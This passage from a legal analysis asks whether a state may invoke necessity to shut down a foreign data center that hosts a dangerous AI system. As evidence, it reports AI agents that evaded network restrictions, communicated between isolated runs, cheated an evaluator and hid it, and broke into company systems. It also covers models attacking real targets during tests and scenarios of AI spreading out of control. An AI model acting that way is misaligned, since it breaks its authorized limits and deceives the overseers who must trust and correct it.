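*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) is the broadest source available to State A. More than 100 experts contributed, and over 30 countries and international organizations nominated members of its advisory panel. State H may have nominated one of the panel's members, which would make the findings awkward for it to dismiss, although the report states that its authors do not necessarily speak for any government. The report found that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. It also found that models were increasingly able to tell a test from real use, so dangerous abilities could go undetected before release.

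These findings have an obvious weakness for State A, because the Court requires proof of a danger and "could not rule out" means only that a danger is possible. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is more cautious still about loss of control. According to Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, the report says that experts' views on how likely it is vary widely. According to AI Governance Tracker's summary, the report says that current systems lacked the capabilities for a full loss of control but were improving in relevant areas.

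That assessment dates from February 2026, and AI has changed quickly since. The Express Tribune's *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* (2026) describes a July report that the complexity of the tasks AI can handle was doubling every four to seven months. State H could not safely rely on the February assessment to judge a system trained in the autumn.

State A had more concrete evidence after the following summer. In its *Thematic Brief on AI Agents*, published in September 2026, the UN scientific panel examined what AI agents had done between May and July during cybersecurity training and tests at OpenAI, a leading AI developer. An AI agent is a system that carries out a task through many steps on its own. With no human directing the individual steps, these agents got around network restrictions, communicated between runs meant to be separate, and cheated an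 evaluator and tried to hide it. They also broke into parts of the systems of OpenAI and of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others.

Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the panel, said that three conditions for losing control had occurred together in a real system: a goal that conflicts with what people intended, the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. The panel also observed that such failures can cross national borders. State A could cite both points with some authority because the General Assembly created the panel and its members serve in a personal capacity. State H might reply that Bengio also chaired the International AI Safety Report, so the two publications are less independent of each other than they appear.

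The panel's conclusions give State A much less support than it needs. The panel did not estimate the probability or timing of a severe loss of control. Its default explanation for the incident was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity practices, although it considered the agents' own goals and concealment the more serious concern. People also stopped the agents. The panel warned that this does not show they could stop more capable ones, but that warning does not establish a peril either. The damage was modest. Scientific American reported that, according to Hugging Face, the intruder had reached several credentials and a limited set of internal datasets, and the company had found no sign of changes to its public models.

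In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of a second set of incidents, which involved its Claude models. In four cases, the models broke into real organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic had told them that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet. The company judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, and it found no attempt at concealment. A developer has little reason to exaggerate its own product's misconduct, so a court would probably give these admissions considerable weight.

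These cases show that a capable model can attack a real target by mistake, which is the sort of accident State A might fear. They also show how much had to go wrong. As is usual in such tests, the models were running without the safeguards that Anthropic builds into its released products. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the company's search of 141,000 transcripts missed the fourth case, and a wider search of 481 million found no others. State A could cite the missed case as proof that even the developer cannot reliably see what its models have done, while State H could cite the wider search as proof that such events are very rare.

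All this evidence concerns AI systems in general or systems other than the one in Hall 1. It could help State A answer the objection that an AI system would never do such a thing, but State A would still need to show that the system in Hall 1 was about to do it. For instance, it could present network records that trace an intrusion in State A's power grid back to Hall 1, together with evidence that the operator had tried and failed to stop the system.

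### How hard it would be to prove in a crisis

An exercise by the American research organization RAND suggests that such evidence would be difficult to gather in time. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes four runs of the same two-hour scenario, all held in 2025. About 50 people, 17 of them current or former US officials, played senior members of the US government advising the president. In the first half, a huge cyberattack through vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was behind it. In the second half, set a week later, the organizers told the participants that autonomous AI agents were responsible and had spread through computer systems worldwide.

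Participants in every session struggled to work out who had carried out the attack, and their response depended on the answer. If China was responsible, they saw an act of war and wanted to prepare for a confrontation around Taiwan, but if an AI system had escaped control, they urgently wanted China's help in locking down networks. They did not think they could prepare for a confrontation with China while also seeking its help.

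State A does not legally need all the information these officials lacked. Germany and the Netherlands both hold that a state may plead necessity before it has established the origin of the danger or whether another state is responsible. So State A does not need to know whether the system in Hall 1 was acting on its own or on a criminal's instructions. But it must know that the danger comes from Hall 1, because disabling the wrong building would cut off 40 hospitals' records without averting the danger.

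Participants also identified a few "no-regret" options, which they would take whoever was to blame, including isolating data centers that the attackers might have compromised. That label makes sense for a government protecting its own infrastructure, but less so when the people harmed are patients in another country. Article 25 also requires stronger proof than the possibility that a data center has been compromised.

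Smith and colleagues' participants also said that uncertainty about further attacks would push them towards more aggressive responses and preventive steps, even disruptive ones, which should worry a host state. This reaction is natural after 26 deaths, but under the law, the less State A knows, the weaker its plea becomes.

The exercise is useful evidence of what experienced people would and would not know during the first week. It does not show how likely such an attack is, because the organizers wrote the AI agents into the story.

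### The sceptics' case

Sceptics can accept every fact about the 2026 incidents and still deny that they point to a coming catastrophe. *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026), published by the technology news site Techdirt, objects to the word "rogue" as an unhelpful anthropomorphism that obscures more important issues. On this view, the software hacked because somebody gave a powerful system a hacking task and a poorly secured test environment. The remedy would be a better test environment, and the episode would be no sign that an AI system might set out to attack the power grid.

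Skorburg (2026) gives a more general reason for doubt in *Will AI Harm Us?*. AI agents have become very capable, but their reliability lags far behind, and he argues that this gap protects people, for now, against an acute AI takeover. A takeover would require an agent to get a long series of steps right while humans tried to stop it. An agent that succeeds at each step 90% of the time and can't correct its mistakes would get through 20 steps only about 12% of the time.

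Sceptics could add that even the people most worried about AI do not describe an imminent peril in the Court's sense. 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI*, from an organization that has ranked loss of control as the world's most pressing problem since 2016, suggests that a global catastrophe could come within one to ten years, but acknowledges that incidents so far have not caused significant damage. A catastrophe that could happen within that period falls far short of one that is "certain and inevitable". Hungary lost its case even though it had better data on the threat to its groundwater than a state would have on the threat from AI.

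This argument is strong against a government that wants to disable a foreign data center because advanced AI is dangerous in general, but weaker against one that has caught a particular system behaving dangerously. Skorburg himself expects the gap between capability and reliability to close eventually. And while unreliability may prevent a takeover, it makes accidents more likely. The Claude models that broke into real companies had misidentified their environment, and a system that makes the same mistake with a hospital network or a dam could kill people without any plan to do so.

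### Whether disabling the servers would avert the harm

State A also has to show that the shutdown would reduce the danger. If the AI system has already copied itself to servers in a dozen countries, cutting the power to one campus removes only one copy. By the second half of the RAND exercise, many participants thought an effective response might be nearly impossible because the agents had spread so widely. The pandemic scenario has a similar problem, because a shutdown cannot contain a virus that has already left the laboratory.

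The International Court of Justice faced a similar difficulty over the Nagymaros dam. Hungary feared that the dam would lower the riverbed downstream and endanger Budapest's drinking water. But dredging for building materials had deepened the river there to the planned level before 1980, so most of the danger existed whether or not Hungary abandoned the dam. Disabling Hall 1 would likewise count little in State A's favor if the same attack would continue from somewhere else.

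However, the shutdown does not have to remove the whole danger. Britain bombed the tanker *Torrey Canyon* after it had spilled large amounts of oil, to burn what remained. Britain offered no legal justification, so the incident is weak evidence on its own, but the International Law Commission treats it as an example of necessity. If Hall 1 was directing the attack and the copies elsewhere were much less dangerous without it, State A could reasonably say that it had safeguarded its population.

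State A would also have to explain what was supposed to happen after 72 hours. When the power returns, the servers will restart, and the AI system may restart with them. A three-day pause protects people only if someone uses the time, for example to repair the weakness in State A's grid that the system was exploiting, or to persuade State H to remove the system before the campus comes back online. If State A had no such plan, State H could argue that the shutdown only postponed the peril.

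The evidence against a dangerous system is weakest early on, when disabling it is most likely to work. The researchers interviewed by IST divide loss of control into five levels of severity. At the third level, people can still intervene and reverse the situation. At the fourth, they may be losing that ability, and the system may already be hiding what it does and working against its safety mechanisms. A government that acts at the third level will find it harder to prove a grave and imminent peril. Waiting for the fourth may give it excellent proof, but by then a shutdown may no longer work. Bengio and colleagues say policymakers face the same "evidence dilemma" over AI in general. State A's plea is strongest once its investigators can trace the attack to Hall 1 but before the system has spread beyond it, a period that might last only a few hours.

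## Acting for the international community

An AI system that could kill people everywhere would threaten State A too. But the system in Hall 1 might threaten only State B, a small country that cannot stop it, while State A is safe and could act. Whether State A can plead necessity then depends on whose interests Article 25 allows a state to protect.

The text of Article 25 does not settle whether a state may act for the international community. Article 25(1)(a) requires that the act be the only way "for the State to safeguard an essential interest", but it does not specify whose interest. In paragraphs 2 and 15 of the Commentary, the International Law Commission includes the interests of the international community as a whole. The 1997 judgment on the Danube dams followed the narrower 1980 draft and covered only the acting state's interests. Hungary was trying to protect its own environment,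 so the judges had no reason to consider whether a state could act for others.

### How the limit disappeared

In June 1999 James Crawford, then the International Law Commission's special rapporteur on state responsibility, proposed a revised article on necessity that still required "an essential interest of that State". His draft, printed in the Commission's report for that year, protected shared interests only from the state pleading necessity. A state that broke an obligation meant to protect a common interest could not make the plea if it seriously impaired that interest.

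The International Law Commission's *Summary record of the 2587th meeting* (1999) reports Crawford's example of apartheid in South West Africa, now Namibia. South Africa had implicitly argued that the policy was necessary to govern the territory well. Ethiopia and Liberia brought the case, but the policy harmed the people of South West Africa. A court that weighed South Africa's interests only against those of Ethiopia and Liberia would have ignored the interests of the victims.

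At the same meeting, Crawford discussed a case the United Kingdom had asked about, in which police officers cross a border to rescue someone from a mob although their state has no particular responsibility for that person. Crawford thought the plea of necessity should cover the officers, but his own draft hardly fitted the case, because saving one stranger abroad is not obviously an essential interest of their state.

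A month later, the Commission's drafting committee removed the limit by deleting "of that State". According to the International Law Commission's *Summary record of the 2605th meeting* (1999), it did so because many members thought that a state should be able to plead necessity to protect an essential interest of the international community as well as its own. The committee's chairman, Enrique Candioti, explained that paragraph 1(a) now "embraced a wider interest".

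The committee also worried about abuse, so it wanted the Commentary to require "some relationship between the acting State and the essential interests being protected". State H could cite this 1999 record, and a cautious court might find the idea attractive, but the Commentary on Article 25 that the Commission adopted two years later, in 2001, contains no such requirement.

Governments paid more attention to other parts of the article. The United Nations summary of their 1999 debate mainly records concerns that states should plead necessity only in extreme cases and should not use it to justify humanitarian intervention by force. The summary for 2000 includes a request to clarify the term "essential interest". *Fourth report on State responsibility* (Crawford, 2001) lists the changes governments had proposed, and none would have restored "of that State". This silence is only weak evidence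 of agreement, especially from the United Kingdom, which wanted the Commission to drop the whole article.

### Who the international community is

France, Mexico and the United Kingdom asked that the article, if it stayed, refer to "the international community of States as a whole". Crawford replied that the International Court of Justice and several treaties used the phrase without "of States", and the International Law Commission kept the shorter wording. Paragraph 18 of the Commentary explains that "of States" belongs in the treaty-law definition of peremptory norms, where it stresses that states have the leading role in making such rules. The shorter wording suggests that an interest can belong to humanity even if governments have not formally declared it.

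The phrase comes from the *Barcelona Traction* case of 1970, in which Belgium sought compensation from Spain for Belgian shareholders in a Canadian company. The Court distinguished what a state owes another state from what it owes the international community as a whole. Lawyers call the second kind obligations *erga omnes*, meaning "owed to all". The Court's examples included the bans on aggression and genocide and the basic rights of the human person. Every state has a legal interest in seeing others respect these obligations.

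That legal interest allows State A to complain when another state breaks such an obligation. It does not by itself allow State A to break a different obligation in response, so State A would still have to rely on Article 25. State A would not have to find a peremptory norm about AI, because the drafting committee regarded the essential interests of the international community as a broader category than peremptory norms. The survival of a large part of humanity would surely fall within that category, whatever the cause of the danger.

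### Seals, fish and the climate

The Commentary's oldest example of a shared interest is Russia's ban on seal hunting in 1893. The International Law Commission identifies the essential interest as the natural environment in an area outside any state's jurisdiction. No international body regulated hunting there. Russia also had its own interest in the seals, because they bred on its islands and it profited from their fur. The dispute is therefore a good precedent for a state that protects everyone's interest along with its own, but not for one with nothing of its own at stake.

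The United States had less success with a similar claim that year. Its lawyers told a tribunal in Paris that it was protecting another seal herd, in the Bering Sea, as a trustee for the benefit of mankind. The tribunal held that the United States had no right to protect the seals beyond the usual three-mile limit, but it set conservation rules for both the Americans and the British. The American argument did not rest on necessity, and the case was separate from the Russian dispute, although a footnote in the June 1999 record confuses the two. But the case shows that judges could accept that a resource needed protection and still reject a state's claim to protect it on its own authority.

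Canada revived the idea in 1995, when its officials seized the *Estai*, a Spanish fishing vessel, on the high seas. Canada said that fish stocks on the Grand Banks were "threatened with extinction" and that the regional fisheries organization had failed to protect them. Spain replied that the seizure violated that organization's rules. The International Court of Justice found that it had no jurisdiction. Canada agreed to release the ship and stop applying the regulations to Spanish and Portuguese vessels, and both sides reserved their legal positions. The existence of a shared fisheries organization made it harder for Canada to present itself as the only one able to protect the stocks.

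All three disputes arose on the high seas. State A would be interfering with equipment on State H's territory, which is a more serious intrusion, so the disputes support State A's case only by analogy.

The Court's July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change is the best recent guide to how judges might describe a global danger. The Court called climate change an "urgent and existential threat". It relied heavily on the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which the participating states accepted as the best available science. It also held that each state owes duties to all other states to protect the climate system from greenhouse gas emissions.

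State A could cite the opinion to show that a court can recognize a danger as everyone's concern. But the Court was explaining what states must do about their own emissions. The General Assembly had not asked it about necessity, and the opinion gives an island state no right to switch off a foreign coal plant. An island that pleaded necessity would also have to contend with the fact that closing one plant would barely change the climate. State A might avoid this problem, since a single data center could be the source of the whole danger. However, its scientific case would be weaker than the island's, because governments do not agree on the risks of AI as they do on the causes of global warming.

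### When State A is in danger too

If the system in Hall 1 threatens everyone, State A can rely on its own essential interest in keeping its people alive, which satisfies even the Court's 1997 wording. Evidence that the whole world was in danger would also be evidence that State A was. State A would not have to invoke the interest of humanity as well, though doing so might help if a court compares what each side stood to lose.

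The disagreement over whose interests count therefore matters least for the worst catastrophes, and more when a danger is large but local or when the acting state has protected itself unusually well. For example, a country that keeps its power grid off the internet might be safe from an attack that would black out its neighbours.

### When only others are in danger

Suppose the system is about to open the gates of State B's largest dam, with 200,000 people living downstream, and State A is on another continent. Lahmann would not let State A plead necessity, because he argues that the plea should be available only to a state that is itself in an emergency. He cites Crawford's remark that necessity stands "at the outer edge of the tolerance of international law" and points out that its strict conditions exist to prevent abuse.

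Lahmann also rejects an analogy with countermeasures, the steps an injured state may take against a wrongdoer. In 2019 Estonia's president, Kersti Kaljulaid, argued that other states should be able to take countermeasures in support of a victim, because the world had long benefited from collective efforts to stop violators. Lahmann replies that there may be no violator to stop in an emergency with an unknown cause.

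Lahmann's reasons are weaker against a plea of necessity made for the whole international community than against one made for State B alone. Crawford made the "outer edge" remark to explain why he had left the precautionary principle out of his draft, and the drafting committee widened the range of protected interests a month later. Lahmann's discussion of collective necessity is about one state acting for another, and does not address the Commentary's references to the international community.

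The Commission's treatment of countermeasures offers a better argument for the narrow reading. It left open in Article 54 whether an uninjured state may take countermeasures, even against a state that has broken an obligation owed to all. It would be odd to leave that question open but allow an unthreatened state to act against State H, which may have done nothing wrong. One can answer that Article 25 has stricter conditions, including an imminent peril and no other way to protect the interest. Still, the Commentary cites no case in which a court upheld a plea made purely for others, so State A would be asking judges to go beyond the cases cited there.

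Overall, the text and drafting history favour letting a state protect an essential interest of the international community, even when its own people are safe. But this does not mean that State A can invoke any interest State B has. Paragraph 15 of the Commentary refers to the interests of "the State and its people" and of the international community, not to State B's particular interests.

State A would have to argue that the deaths of 200,000 people concern humanity as a whole. It could cite *Barcelona Traction*, where the Court included basic human rights among the concerns of all states, but nobody has set a threshold for how much harm is enough. If the attack would only stop State B's trains for a week, State B would have to act itself and plead its own interest.

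A court might also revive the drafting committee's idea of a relationship between State A and the interest it protects. State A could point to its citizens living below the dam, or to a treaty under which it helps State B secure its infrastructure. Other connections could hurt State A's case. If its government had funded and trained the system before the system moved to Hall 1, State A would have a relationship with the danger, but State H could argue that State A had contributed to the emergency and therefore lost the plea.

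### When a threatened state asks for help

State B might invite State A to disable the data center. The invitation cannot replace State H's consent, because the obligation at issue is owed to State H, but it can change which state carries out the shutdown.

Lahmann extends his pipeline example. Norway's experts know how to disable the server near Moscow but lack the code to get into it, and the United States already has access. If American officials carried out the operation, the United States would need its own defence. If they gave the code to Norway and Norwegian officials used it, the relevant rule would be Article 16, under which a state is responsible for knowingly helping another to commit an internationally wrongful act. If Norway's plea succeeded, there might be no wrongful act for the United States to have helped with.

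Whether a state that helps another needs its own defence depends on whether a plea of necessity makes the act lawful or only removes responsibility for it. Helmut Aust, an international lawyer whose work Lahmann discusses, argues that the act remains unlawful, so a helper would need its own defence. Crawford leaned the same way in 1999. He compared a killing in self-defence, which is lawful, with a killing by an insane person, which the law only excuses, and thought necessity was closer to an excuse. But the Commission did not include this distinction in its Articles. Lahmann finds good arguments on both sides but thinks it difficult to ignore the text, under which a successful plea precludes wrongfulness.

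State A would therefore be safer giving State B the tools than using them itself. But if State A's engineers prepared the whole operation and a State B official merely pressed a key, a court could still treat the shutdown as State A's own act. State A would also be relying on State B's plea, which might fail if, for example, State B had ignored basic security for years. Lahmann notes that a state that helps another without knowing the relevant facts is not responsible under Article 16. However, it cannot avoid responsibility by deliberately ignoring credible evidence that the act is illegal.

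A rule against such help would harm small states most. A state with advanced cyber forces can disable a server itself and plead necessity. State B could raise the same defence, but it lacks the means to disable the server without help.

### Whether states treat AI catastrophe as a shared concern

State H might object that AI regulation is a domestic matter. State A could cite several international texts in reply, though some deal with catastrophe more directly than others.

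The most useful document is probably the Bletchley Declaration, which 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed at a summit in Britain in November 2023. They recognized that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", and described many AI risks as "inherently international in nature". At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, ministers from 27 countries and the European Union issued a more detailed statement, which China did not join. They mentioned systems that might evade human oversight or copy themselves without permission, which is close to what State A fears from Hall 1.

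The UN General Assembly has more members but has been less specific. In March 2024 it adopted by consensus a resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI. The resolution covers only non-military AI, focuses on sustainable development and does not mention a loss of human control. In August 2025 the Assembly created a regular global dialogue on governing AI and the scientific panel whose 2026 findings State A might cite as evidence. Creating the panel shows that governments saw a common need for information, but the panel's warnings are not statements by those governments.

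Support for joint statements has also been uneven. The United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign the declaration from the Paris summit in February 2025. They had their own objections to that text, and neither withdrew from the Bletchley Declaration, but a court would hesitate to find a settled consensus in statements whose signatories change from year to year.

None of these texts is binding. The International Court of Justice said in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons that General Assembly resolutions can be evidence of a legal rule, depending on their content and the circumstances of their adoption. No resolution on AI contains a rule about disabling foreign data centers, so State A could not derive a right to do so from one. It could cite the texts to show that governments regard catastrophic AI risk as the kind of danger that concerns everyone, which State H would find hard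 to deny if it had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration. State A would still need other evidence about Hall 1.

They could even hurt State A's case, because they repeatedly call for international cooperation. In paragraph 15 of the Commentary, the International Law Commission says that the "only way" to protect an interest may be through joint action or an international organization. If State A had known about the danger for ten days and told no other government, State H could cite State A's signature to argue that it had skipped an obvious step.

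### The comparison with asteroids

Governments have thought more carefully about asteroid impacts, another danger that a few states might have to avert on behalf of everyone. The Space Mission Planning Advisory Group, a forum of space agencies set up on the recommendation of a UN committee, plans responses to such threats. Its legal working group noted in a 2020 report that deflecting a large asteroid at short notice might require a nuclear explosion, which the 1963 treaty banning most nuclear tests prohibits in outer space. The working group discussed necessity as a possible defence for a state that broke the rules to prevent an impact.

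In February 2025, astronomers briefly estimated about a 3% chance that 2024 YR4, an asteroid big enough to devastate a city, would hit the Earth in 2032. The possible impact sites stretched from the eastern Pacific across northern South America and Africa to South Asia. The United States, which had changed an asteroid's orbit in a test in 2022, lay outside that zone. On the narrow reading, it could not have pleaded necessity if it had used a nuclear device against the asteroid solely to save people in Lagos or Mumbai. It would be strange if that rescue were unlawful, which is a good reason to prefer the broader reading.

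By the end of the month, further observations had reduced the chance of impact almost to zero. Astronomers in any country could check the calculation, and governments would have had years to agree on a mission, whereas State A might have hours and evidence that only its own intelligence services had seen. A successful deflection need not interrupt anyone's medical care, although a failed one could move the impact from one country to another. State A's shutdown, however, is certain to affect hospitals and banks. The asteroid case therefore supports State A's claim that it may protect the interests of the international community, but does little to show that this shutdown is acceptable.

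### Self-appointed guardians

Critics of the broader reading fear that powerful states would appoint themselves guardians of humanity. Lahmann reports that, while the Articles were being drafted, scholars objected that the plea of necessity inherently favours the powerful. Allowing a state to plead necessity on behalf of others would increase that advantage. When a government must show that its own people are in danger, others can check at least part of its claim, whereas almost any government can claim to speak for humanity. Only a few countries could remotely shut down a well-defended data center, so in practice those countries would decide which foreign AI systems were too dangerous to run.

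The broader reading still limits what these states may do. A state that sends troops or bombers to protect others could not rely on Article 25, because the International Law Commission left forcible humanitarian intervention outside it. A state that acts for others must also prove the peril and meet every other condition, and it is not the sole judge of either its own interests or humanity's.

These limits are most effective when a court applies them, but many disputes never reach one. State A might not have accepted the jurisdiction of any court that could hear State H's complaint. State H would then have to rely on protests and pressure from other governments, which tend to be less effective against a powerful state.

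The narrow reading would not solve this problem, because a powerful state could usually describe a global danger as a danger to itself. It would mainly prevent rescues by states that were not in danger themselves, which are a less likely form of abuse than self-interest disguised as a rescue. It would be more useful to expect a state that claims to act for everyone to first share its evidence with other governments, ask the people in danger what they want and try to act jointly, if there is time. A court could treat a failure to do so as a sign that the shutdown was not the only way to stop the danger.

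Crawford's view of compensation would also discourage opportunists. He argued in 1999 that a state pleading necessity acts in its own interests "or in other interests of concern to it", and should bear the financial consequences as far as is fair. State H's patients and banks did not agree to pay for the rescue, and State A could ask the other countries it had saved to contribute. Compensation is therefore less harsh on State A than it may seem, even if State A saved the whole world at its own expense.

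## What the host state can count as essential

State H would probably complain that the shutdown kept its hospitals from opening patients' records, stopped benefit payments, and made cards fail in its shops. It would probably also complain that a foreign government had interfered with equipment on its soil, that its national AI programme lost three days of work, that investors were alarmed, and that the company that owns the campus lost revenue. Only some of these complaints concern an essential interest of State H, and it cannot use the others to defeat the plea under Article 25(1)(b), however serious the harm.

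### Holding State A to its own claims

State H's easiest argument is that State A has already conceded the point. The argument has three premises:

1. "Essential interest" has the same meaning for the acting state and the host state.
2. State A has called its own banking system or power supply an essential interest, in its national position or in its plea.
3. People in State H depend on banks and electricity in much the same way as people in State A.

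If these are true, State A cannot deny that State H's banks and power supply are essential too. Governments' statements support using the term in the same sense for both states. In the Dutch position, which CCDCOE reproduces, the government uses "essential interests" both for what it would protect and for what it must spare. It first rules out "serious interference" with another state's essential interests, and later rules out any interference.

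State A might dispute the third premise, since countries differ in what they depend on. Arimatsu and Schmitt (2021), in *The Plea of Necessity*, give the example of a port, which would probably be an essential interest for a country that imports most of its food and medicine by sea but might not be for one that relies on roads. Similarly, card payments matter less where most people use cash. This reply is fair, but it disputes the facts about State H, not the meaning of "essential". State H could answer it with figures on how its people pay.

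Article 25 already treats the two states differently, because State A must show a grave and imminent peril, while the question for State H is whether the impairment was serious. State A might also argue that saving an interest and sacrificing one call for different thresholds. It could cite Manton's description of necessity as breaking an obligation owed to a "less imperilled State" to claim that the state in greater danger deserves a more generous definition of "essential". But giving the word two meanings would count the difference between the states twice.

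If the thresholds differed, State H would have the better claim to the lower one. Arimatsu and Schmitt would interpret State A's conditions restrictively, because State A is exempting itself from the law and harming a state that may have nothing to do with the danger. If it was doubtful whether the impairment was serious, they would also decide in State H's favour.

### How the law ranks public services

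State H's hospital records, benefit payments and card payments are its strongest examples of essential interests, especially if it had passed laws to protect them before the dispute. Lahmann thinks treating critical infrastructure as essential is fairly uncontroversial, although states define such infrastructure differently.

The United Kingdom added data centers to its critical national infrastructure on 12 September 2024. This category covers infrastructure whose loss could do major damage to essential public services, emergency systems, national security, defence or the functioning of the state (Cook, *Data centres given Critical National Infrastructure status in UK*). The new status entitles data centers to government support in a critical incident, according to ITPro's *Data centers will now be classed as critical national infrastructure*.

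British ministers could also cite a past outage. The UK Government's *Data centres*, a policy paper updated in March 2026, describes how two data centers serving one hospital trust failed during a heatwave in July 2022, taking down most clinical computer systems at three hospitals.

The 2024 designation came without minimum security standards, so the government proposed some. The UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025) has a clause headed "Data centres to be regulated as essential services". Operators would have to manage risks to their systems and report significant incidents. Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) gives the deadlines as 24 hours for a first notice and 72 hours for a full report. It says operators would then have to identify and inform the customers they think the incident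 harmed. These records would help State H show who had lost what. The bill was not yet law in late November 2026, and the House of Lords planned to return to it on 7 December.

Singapore passed its own law in October 2026. Lee (2026), in *Major data centres to meet strict security, resilience rules*, reports that about two-thirds of the country's 70 data centers will need licences. The regulator can fine companies up to S$1 million or 10% of their turnover in Singapore.

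European Union law focuses more on what the servers are used for. The NIS2 directive, a 2022 law on cybersecurity, lists health, banking, public administration and digital infrastructure, which includes data centers, among its sectors of high criticality. Since January 2025, the Digital Operational Resilience Act has required banks to test their systems and prepare for the failure of technology suppliers, and it allows European supervisors to designate suppliers as critical to the financial sector. If State H were an EU member, these rules would largely cover its own services in Hall 2 and Hall 3.

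Agreement between countries is also useful, because a single government would find it harder to arrange. *Beyond Self-Defense and Countermeasures* (Schaller, 2017) describes a common definition of critical infrastructure that Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States proposed in 2014. All five included communications, energy, health care, transport and water. Several also named banking, government facilities and information technology. On this list, State H's hospital records would have the strongest support, and its banks and benefit system slightly less. Schaller cautions that China, Russia and some other states have different preferences.

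A United Nations group of government experts agreed in 2015 on a norm against using cyber operations to damage or impair critical infrastructure that serves the public. The General Assembly called on all states to be guided by the group's report. State H could cite the norm as evidence that governments think such infrastructure deserves special protection. But the norm is voluntary, and it covers only conduct that is contrary to a state's obligations under international law. State A would reply that the shutdown is not wrongful if its plea succeeds, so State H cannot use the norm to defeat the plea without first assuming that the plea fails.

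### Why a label is evidence but not proof

A government could label everything essential, so its label alone can't settle what is. Arimatsu and Schmitt call a state's own designation instructive because it shows how much the state values the infrastructure, but they think a court should decide objectively whether the interest is essential in the circumstances.

Schaller worries that states pleading necessity would use it as a pretext for escaping inconvenient obligations if they could decide for themselves which interests are essential. A host state with the same freedom could block almost every plea by declaring each server on its territory essential. Schaller cites the international lawyer Sarah Heathcote, who would require some social consensus in the international community that the interest is essential. Hospital records would easily pass that test, unlike a government's collection of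 promotional videos.

The British bill's definition of an "essential service" only loosely matches what people need. It would cover data centers mainly by their electrical capacity for computing equipment, starting at 1 megawatt, or 10 megawatts if the site serves only its owner. A 2-megawatt commercial hall full of video-game servers would therefore provide an "essential service", while a half-megawatt hall holding a hospital's records would normally fall outside the rules. The government would also exempt sites that the intelligence agencies run or that handle secret government data, which may be among the country's most important. A capacity threshold is a sensible way for a regulator to decide whom to supervise, but a court applying Article 25 would need to know what the servers were doing.

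The court should give more weight to a state's labeling of a service as essential if the label placed a burden on someone. For example, State H's claim that the services were essential would be credible if it had required operators to buy backup generators and had fined those who refused.

### Whether sovereignty itself is enough

State H might prefer an argument that does not depend on hospitals or banks:

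1. A state's sovereignty over its territory is an essential interest.
2. Any intrusion into systems on that territory seriously impairs its sovereignty.
3. Therefore, the plea of necessity can never excuse an intrusion.

On this argument, State A could not switch off one empty server for a minute to save a million lives.

It is hard to deny that sovereignty is an essential interest. Schaller suggests that a state might rely on its territorial integrity and political independence when it pleads necessity, and if State A can rely on them, so can State H. Reasoning by definition in this way also has some support. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a 2017 study of the law on cyber operations by an international group of experts, records a disagreement about whether necessity can excuse force. Arimatsu and Schmitt report that some of the experts thought it could not, partly because force by definition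 harms an essential interest of the other state, while others would have allowed it in limited circumstances.

The claim that any intrusion seriously impairs sovereignty is weak. Article 25 applies only when a state has broken an obligation. If every breach of the duty to respect sovereignty were a serious impairment, no state could ever plead necessity for breaching that duty, and the word "seriously" would have no effect.

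Governments have not limited the necessity plea in this way, although State H could reply that the plea would still be available for unpaid debts and abandoned dams. Norway's national position allows a state to disrupt a harmful cyber operation run from a third country "even if this violates the territorial sovereignty of the third State". In the *Caroline* affair, the British envoy Lord Ashburton said that an overpowering necessity could suspend respect for another state's territory, though only "for the shortest possible period". The law on force has changed since the *Caroline* affair, but the International Law Commission singled out force in its Commentary, which would have been unnecessary if every violation of territory already defeated the plea.

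Kurosaki thinks customary law is moving towards the French and African Union view that any unauthorized access breaches sovereignty. This trend does not help State H here, because if more trivial intrusions count as breaches, it is less plausible that every breach is a serious impairment.

Sovereignty could still defeat the plea if State A took away much of State H's ability to govern, for example by controlling Hall 2 for six months and leaving State H unable to collect taxes or pay its officials. After a 72-hour shutdown, State H would do better to rely on the harm to patients and benefit claimants.

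### A national AI programme

State H might also say that Hall 1 is essential because the state's future depends on AI. Many governments now make similar claims. Kurosaki defines AI sovereignty as a state's capacity to develop, deploy and control AI systems free from foreign dependence or manipulation. According to an index he cites, more than 50 countries had nearly 130 national initiatives with this aim by January 2026. A British government plan describes computing infrastructure for AI as "critical strategic assets", and a US executive order of June 2026 directs federal agencies to prioritize the cyber defence of AI systems as critical national infrastructure.

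Researchers at the University of Maryland and Sandia National Laboratory treat AI as an instrument of national power. They compare it to combat aircraft, since a country that buys aircraft it cannot build depends on a supplier who can cut it off (Help Net Security, *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations*). Much of a country's AI capability also sits in a few large buildings that an enemy can find. In March 2026, Iran targeted two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates, and debris from a drone damaged a third in Bahrain, causing outages across the region.

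This writing shows that governments value AI, but much of what they value is an advantage over rivals, which is no more essential for State H than for State A. Kurosaki himself warns that domestic legislation is not *opinio juris*, a state's belief that international law requires or permits something. The Maryland and Sandia model is qualitative, so it cannot show how much a country would lose if one data hall shut down.

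State H has a better claim if losing its AI would leave it defenceless or unable to run basic services. Arimatsu and Schmitt include national security and overall economic well-being among the essential interests of every state. If State H's armed forces used the model in Hall 1 to detect incoming missiles, the essential interest would be the missile warning, and the hall would matter because it provided it. A foreign company that rented the whole hall to customers abroad would do little for State H's independence, even though the servers were in State H.

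Whether State H can count its interest in Hall 1 as essential depends largely on whether the hall is training a model or running one. Interrupting a training run delays a product that nobody uses yet, and developers can usually resume from a saved copy. A finished model may already be used to dispatch ambulances. State H's interest in that service would remain essential even if the same model were attacking State A's power grid, because Article 25 has no exception for services that depend on the source of the danger.

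### Investment income

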